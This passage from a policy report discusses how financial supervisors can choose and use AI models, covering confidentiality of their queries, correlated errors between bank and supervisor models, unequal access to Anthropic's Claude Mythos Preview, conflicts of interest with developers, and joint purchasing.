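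Summaries can also shape decisions, for instance by leaving out a sentence that would have worried an examiner. Researchers at the Bank of Italy found that people with more education and greater familiarity with the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer summaries written by humans. This preference does not prove that the human summaries were more accurate, but experienced examiners resemble those readers, and an authority should ask them what a summary left out before letting anyone rely on one.

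### What a foreign company could learn

In the Cambridge survey, 73% of respondents considered data privacy and protection a risk, a higher share than for any other risk (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*). A supervisor has more to lose than a bank because it holds confidential information about every bank in the country.

Even the questions a supervisor asks can be sensitive. If an examiner asks a model ten questions in one afternoon about a particular bank's cash reserves, anyone who reads the developer's logs could guess that the bank is in trouble. If that guess got out, depositors might rush to withdraw their money. A foreign government might also order the developer to hand over the logs. And if the authority uses the model to search its payment system for weaknesses, the answers are in effect a list of ways to attack that system.

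There seems to be no public case of a supervisor's records leaking through a model developer. Still, an authority may have no right to risk other people's secrets. A foreign authority may stop sharing its inspection reports if they end up in a developer's logs.

### When the bank and its supervisor use the same model

Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to write its risk report, and the supervisor uses the same model to check the report for faults. The model may miss the same faults when checking the report that it missed when writing it. The bank could also test drafts on the model until it flagged no more faults, and then submit a report that would probably pass the supervisor's check.

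The evidence for this danger is indirect, as no published study seems to have tested a bank's model against its supervisor's. Models often make the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges tend to favour the answers of models similar to themselves. The problem could also arise inside one authority. Araujo and colleagues suggest that one AI agent could estimate missing values in a set of statistics while another checks the estimates. If both agents run on the same model, the check may be less reliable than it appears.

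A supervisor could use its own archives to measure how often the two models miss the same faults, as it can with old fraud cases. Suppose it takes 200 old reports, each with one fault that inspectors later confirmed. The model that the banks use misses 40 of the faults, and the model that the supervisor is considering misses 30. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 6 of the same faults (40 × 30/200), but they both miss 24. The supervisor's model finds 85% of the faults overall, but only 16 of the 40 that the banks' model missed.

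Now suppose a third model misses 36 faults, including only ten of the 40 that the banks missed. It is slightly worse overall but better for checking the banks, because it finds the other 30. An authority that bought the model with the highest overall score would choose the wrong one.

To run this test, the supervisor has to know which models its banks use, and it has to repeat the test when those models change. It should still make some use of the banks' model, since staff can learn the model's weaknesses that way. But to check the banks' work, it needs a model that makes different mistakes.

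### Unequal access to Claude Mythos Preview

Some models are not for sale to every authority that wants one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it to a limited group so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. About 50 organisations had access at first, including JPMorgan Chase, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). In June the number grew to roughly 200, including the US government, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

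The US central bank was not among them, although the model's developer is American. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. The Treasury was still seeking access at the time, Semafor reported. The Fed lacked access for at least three months. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that the Fed was still asking for it and that "We are not the deciders as to who has access". CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had received the model since then.

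Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also warned banks' technology, security and risk chiefs in an email on 29 April that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The email became public, with parts blacked out, through an access-to-information request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). A supervisor can give such advice without using the model, but its staff cannot check for themselves how much less time the banks have unless they can use it.

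Outside the United States, Anthropic at first shared Mythos only with Britain, according to index.vn. The AI Security Institute probably had access, since *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes a September release as the first to bypass it. British banks still lacked access in May. *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* (iTnews) reports that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, believed Anthropic was willing to let them try the model but the American government's process was holding this up. The White House had opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, according to *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* (The Next Web). By mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mostly the local operations of American lenders, according to *UK banks' lack of Mythos access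 a wake-up call* (Seers).

Japan got further by negotiating with the American government. In May, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, promised that the Japanese government and trusted Japanese banks would get access within about two weeks. They were still waiting on 29 May, according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), which supervises the country's banks. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 2 June that access had been granted.

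The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) gives some of the terms. Each bank made its own arrangement with Anthropic, without government funding. Katayama would not name the banks or say how many there were. Specialists from the banks' software suppliers would do much of the practical testing, since few banks write all their own code. Japan had argued that finance needed early access because it depends on cross-border transactions and is a licensed industry everywhere.

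Katayama did not say whether the Bank of Japan was among the users. The central bank had joined a working group on AI threats in May alongside Anthropic's Japanese company, according to MLex (2026), but membership does not imply access to a model. No central bank outside the United States seems to have announced that it has Mythos.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU agency with access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the American export order cut ENISA off, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

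Japan was in a better position than ENISA in June, partly because it was still setting up its testing and had little work to interrupt. Even so, four days after the order, Katayama had received no official explanation from Washington. At another Financial Services Agency press conference, on 16 June, Katayama asked that Japan be treated on a "most-favored basis" if the American government controlled what Anthropic could disclose.

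Japan and ENISA also had access to OpenAI's models, so losing Mythos did not leave them without any advanced model for finding weaknesses. This is a good reason for an authority to have a second supplier, although both suppliers here are subject to the same government.

### Buying from a company the authority oversees

In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to provide its Claude platform to firms in the second group of the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026). The FCA is one of the three regulators that would oversee Anthropic if the Treasury designated it. The FCA benefits only indirectly, since the platform goes to the firms, but it might still hesitate to recommend strict measures against a company that supports one of its programmes.

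Authorities have had this kind of conflict of interest for years. Many of them write their reports in Microsoft's software, and both Britain and the EU have designated Microsoft. The conflict matters if the authority could not manage without the supplier, because an authority that would lose its own email if it restricted a provider has a reason to be lenient.

The conflict is sharper when a developer rations access than when a supervisor buys office software at the usual price. A place on a list of 200 organisations is a favour, and an authority that hopes for one may avoid criticising the company that grants it. According to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board about Mythos. The Board was preparing its sound practices for AI at the time. There is no sign that the briefing softened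 its advice. In its June draft, the Board still accepted that a bank might have to go without a model whose developer disclosed too little.

An authority can reduce the conflict of interest by having one group of staff buy models and another oversee their developers. It should pay the normal price, publicly disclose any free service it accepts, and refuse terms that would let the developer review the authority's findings before publication. It should also be able to stop using the model within days, which it can show by doing so once a year.

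### Choosing and using a model

No single model suits all of an authority's work. A sensible division might look like this:

| Work | Model and host | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising public documents | A leading foreign model, through an API or a cloud company | Staff check the result |
| Reading filings and inspection reports | An open-weight model on the authority's own machines | No connection to outside companies |
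| Finding weaknesses in the authority's software | The best model available | An isolated copy of the code, with passwords and live data removed |
| Selecting filings or banks for examination | A model that makes different mistakes from the banks' models | Random checks of what the tool passed over |

The model for confidential work can be small. Araujo and colleagues point out that an organisation can adapt a small language model to a specialised task on its own computers. But someone has to maintain it, and if a supervisor with four AI specialists assigns one to this full time, only three are left to examine other institutions' models. In a small country, it would make more sense for the supervisor to share machines and staff with the central bank, provided each institution can keep its files separate.

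When a model runs elsewhere, the authority needs much the same contract terms as a bank. It should also forbid the developer to train on the authority's data, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and get written permission to publish its test results. A second supplier, like a bank's fallback, is worth having only if staff use it regularly.

The authority should also record each use of a model that influences a decision. The record should include the model's version and host, the question, the answer, any changes staff made and the name of the person who decided. Suppose the authority learns in October that the version it used over the summer misread tables of bank capital. If the model influenced 12 of the authority's 300 decisions that summer, the authority could use its records to find and review those 12 instead of reviewing all 300. A bank that challenges a decision in court may also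 demand to know what part the model played.

### Joint purchasing as a source of information

A small supervisor is a minor customer on its own. If it has 500 staff and pays $30 a month for each, it spends $180,000 a year, less than a third of the $584,000 that the developer in the invented example earns from the country's fraud checks. Twenty such authorities buying together would spend $3.6 million a year. If the supervisor's government bought on the same terms for 50,000 officials, the contract would be worth $18 million a year, about 31 times as much as the fraud checks.

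Supervisors' leverage as customers could be enough to obtain information that the developer can easily provide. They could ask for its incident reports, its tests of each new version, a list of its subcontractors and early notice of model retirements. The request should cover the developer's API as well as the office assistant they are buying, because the fraud-screening vendors depend on the API. The contract must also allow the authority to use the answers in its supervision and share them with other supervisors. Under an ordinary confidentiality clause, the purchasing department might learn about a serious weakness and be unable to tell the authority's own examiners.

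Joint buyers could also turn Japan's request for most-favoured treatment into a contract term. If the developer gave any other financial authority a report about the same service, it would have to offer the buyers that report too, with other customers' details removed. A small country would then benefit from what larger ones had negotiated. The developer would probably insist on an exception for information that a regulator had demanded by law, which would exclude some of the most useful reports.

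A supervisor cannot easily use a purchase contract to find out who else uses the model, because the developer owes its other customers confidentiality, so it still has to learn that from its banks and their vendors. A developer would also be unlikely to reveal how it trained its model for the sake of an $18 million contract if it thought rivals could use the information.

Buying together also does little when the developer's government controls access. The Next Web reports that euro area finance ministers met in May to discuss Mythos and made it clearer that Europe expected equal treatment, but reached no agreement. Japan got access a few weeks later through a promise from the US Treasury, although it is a far smaller market than the euro area.
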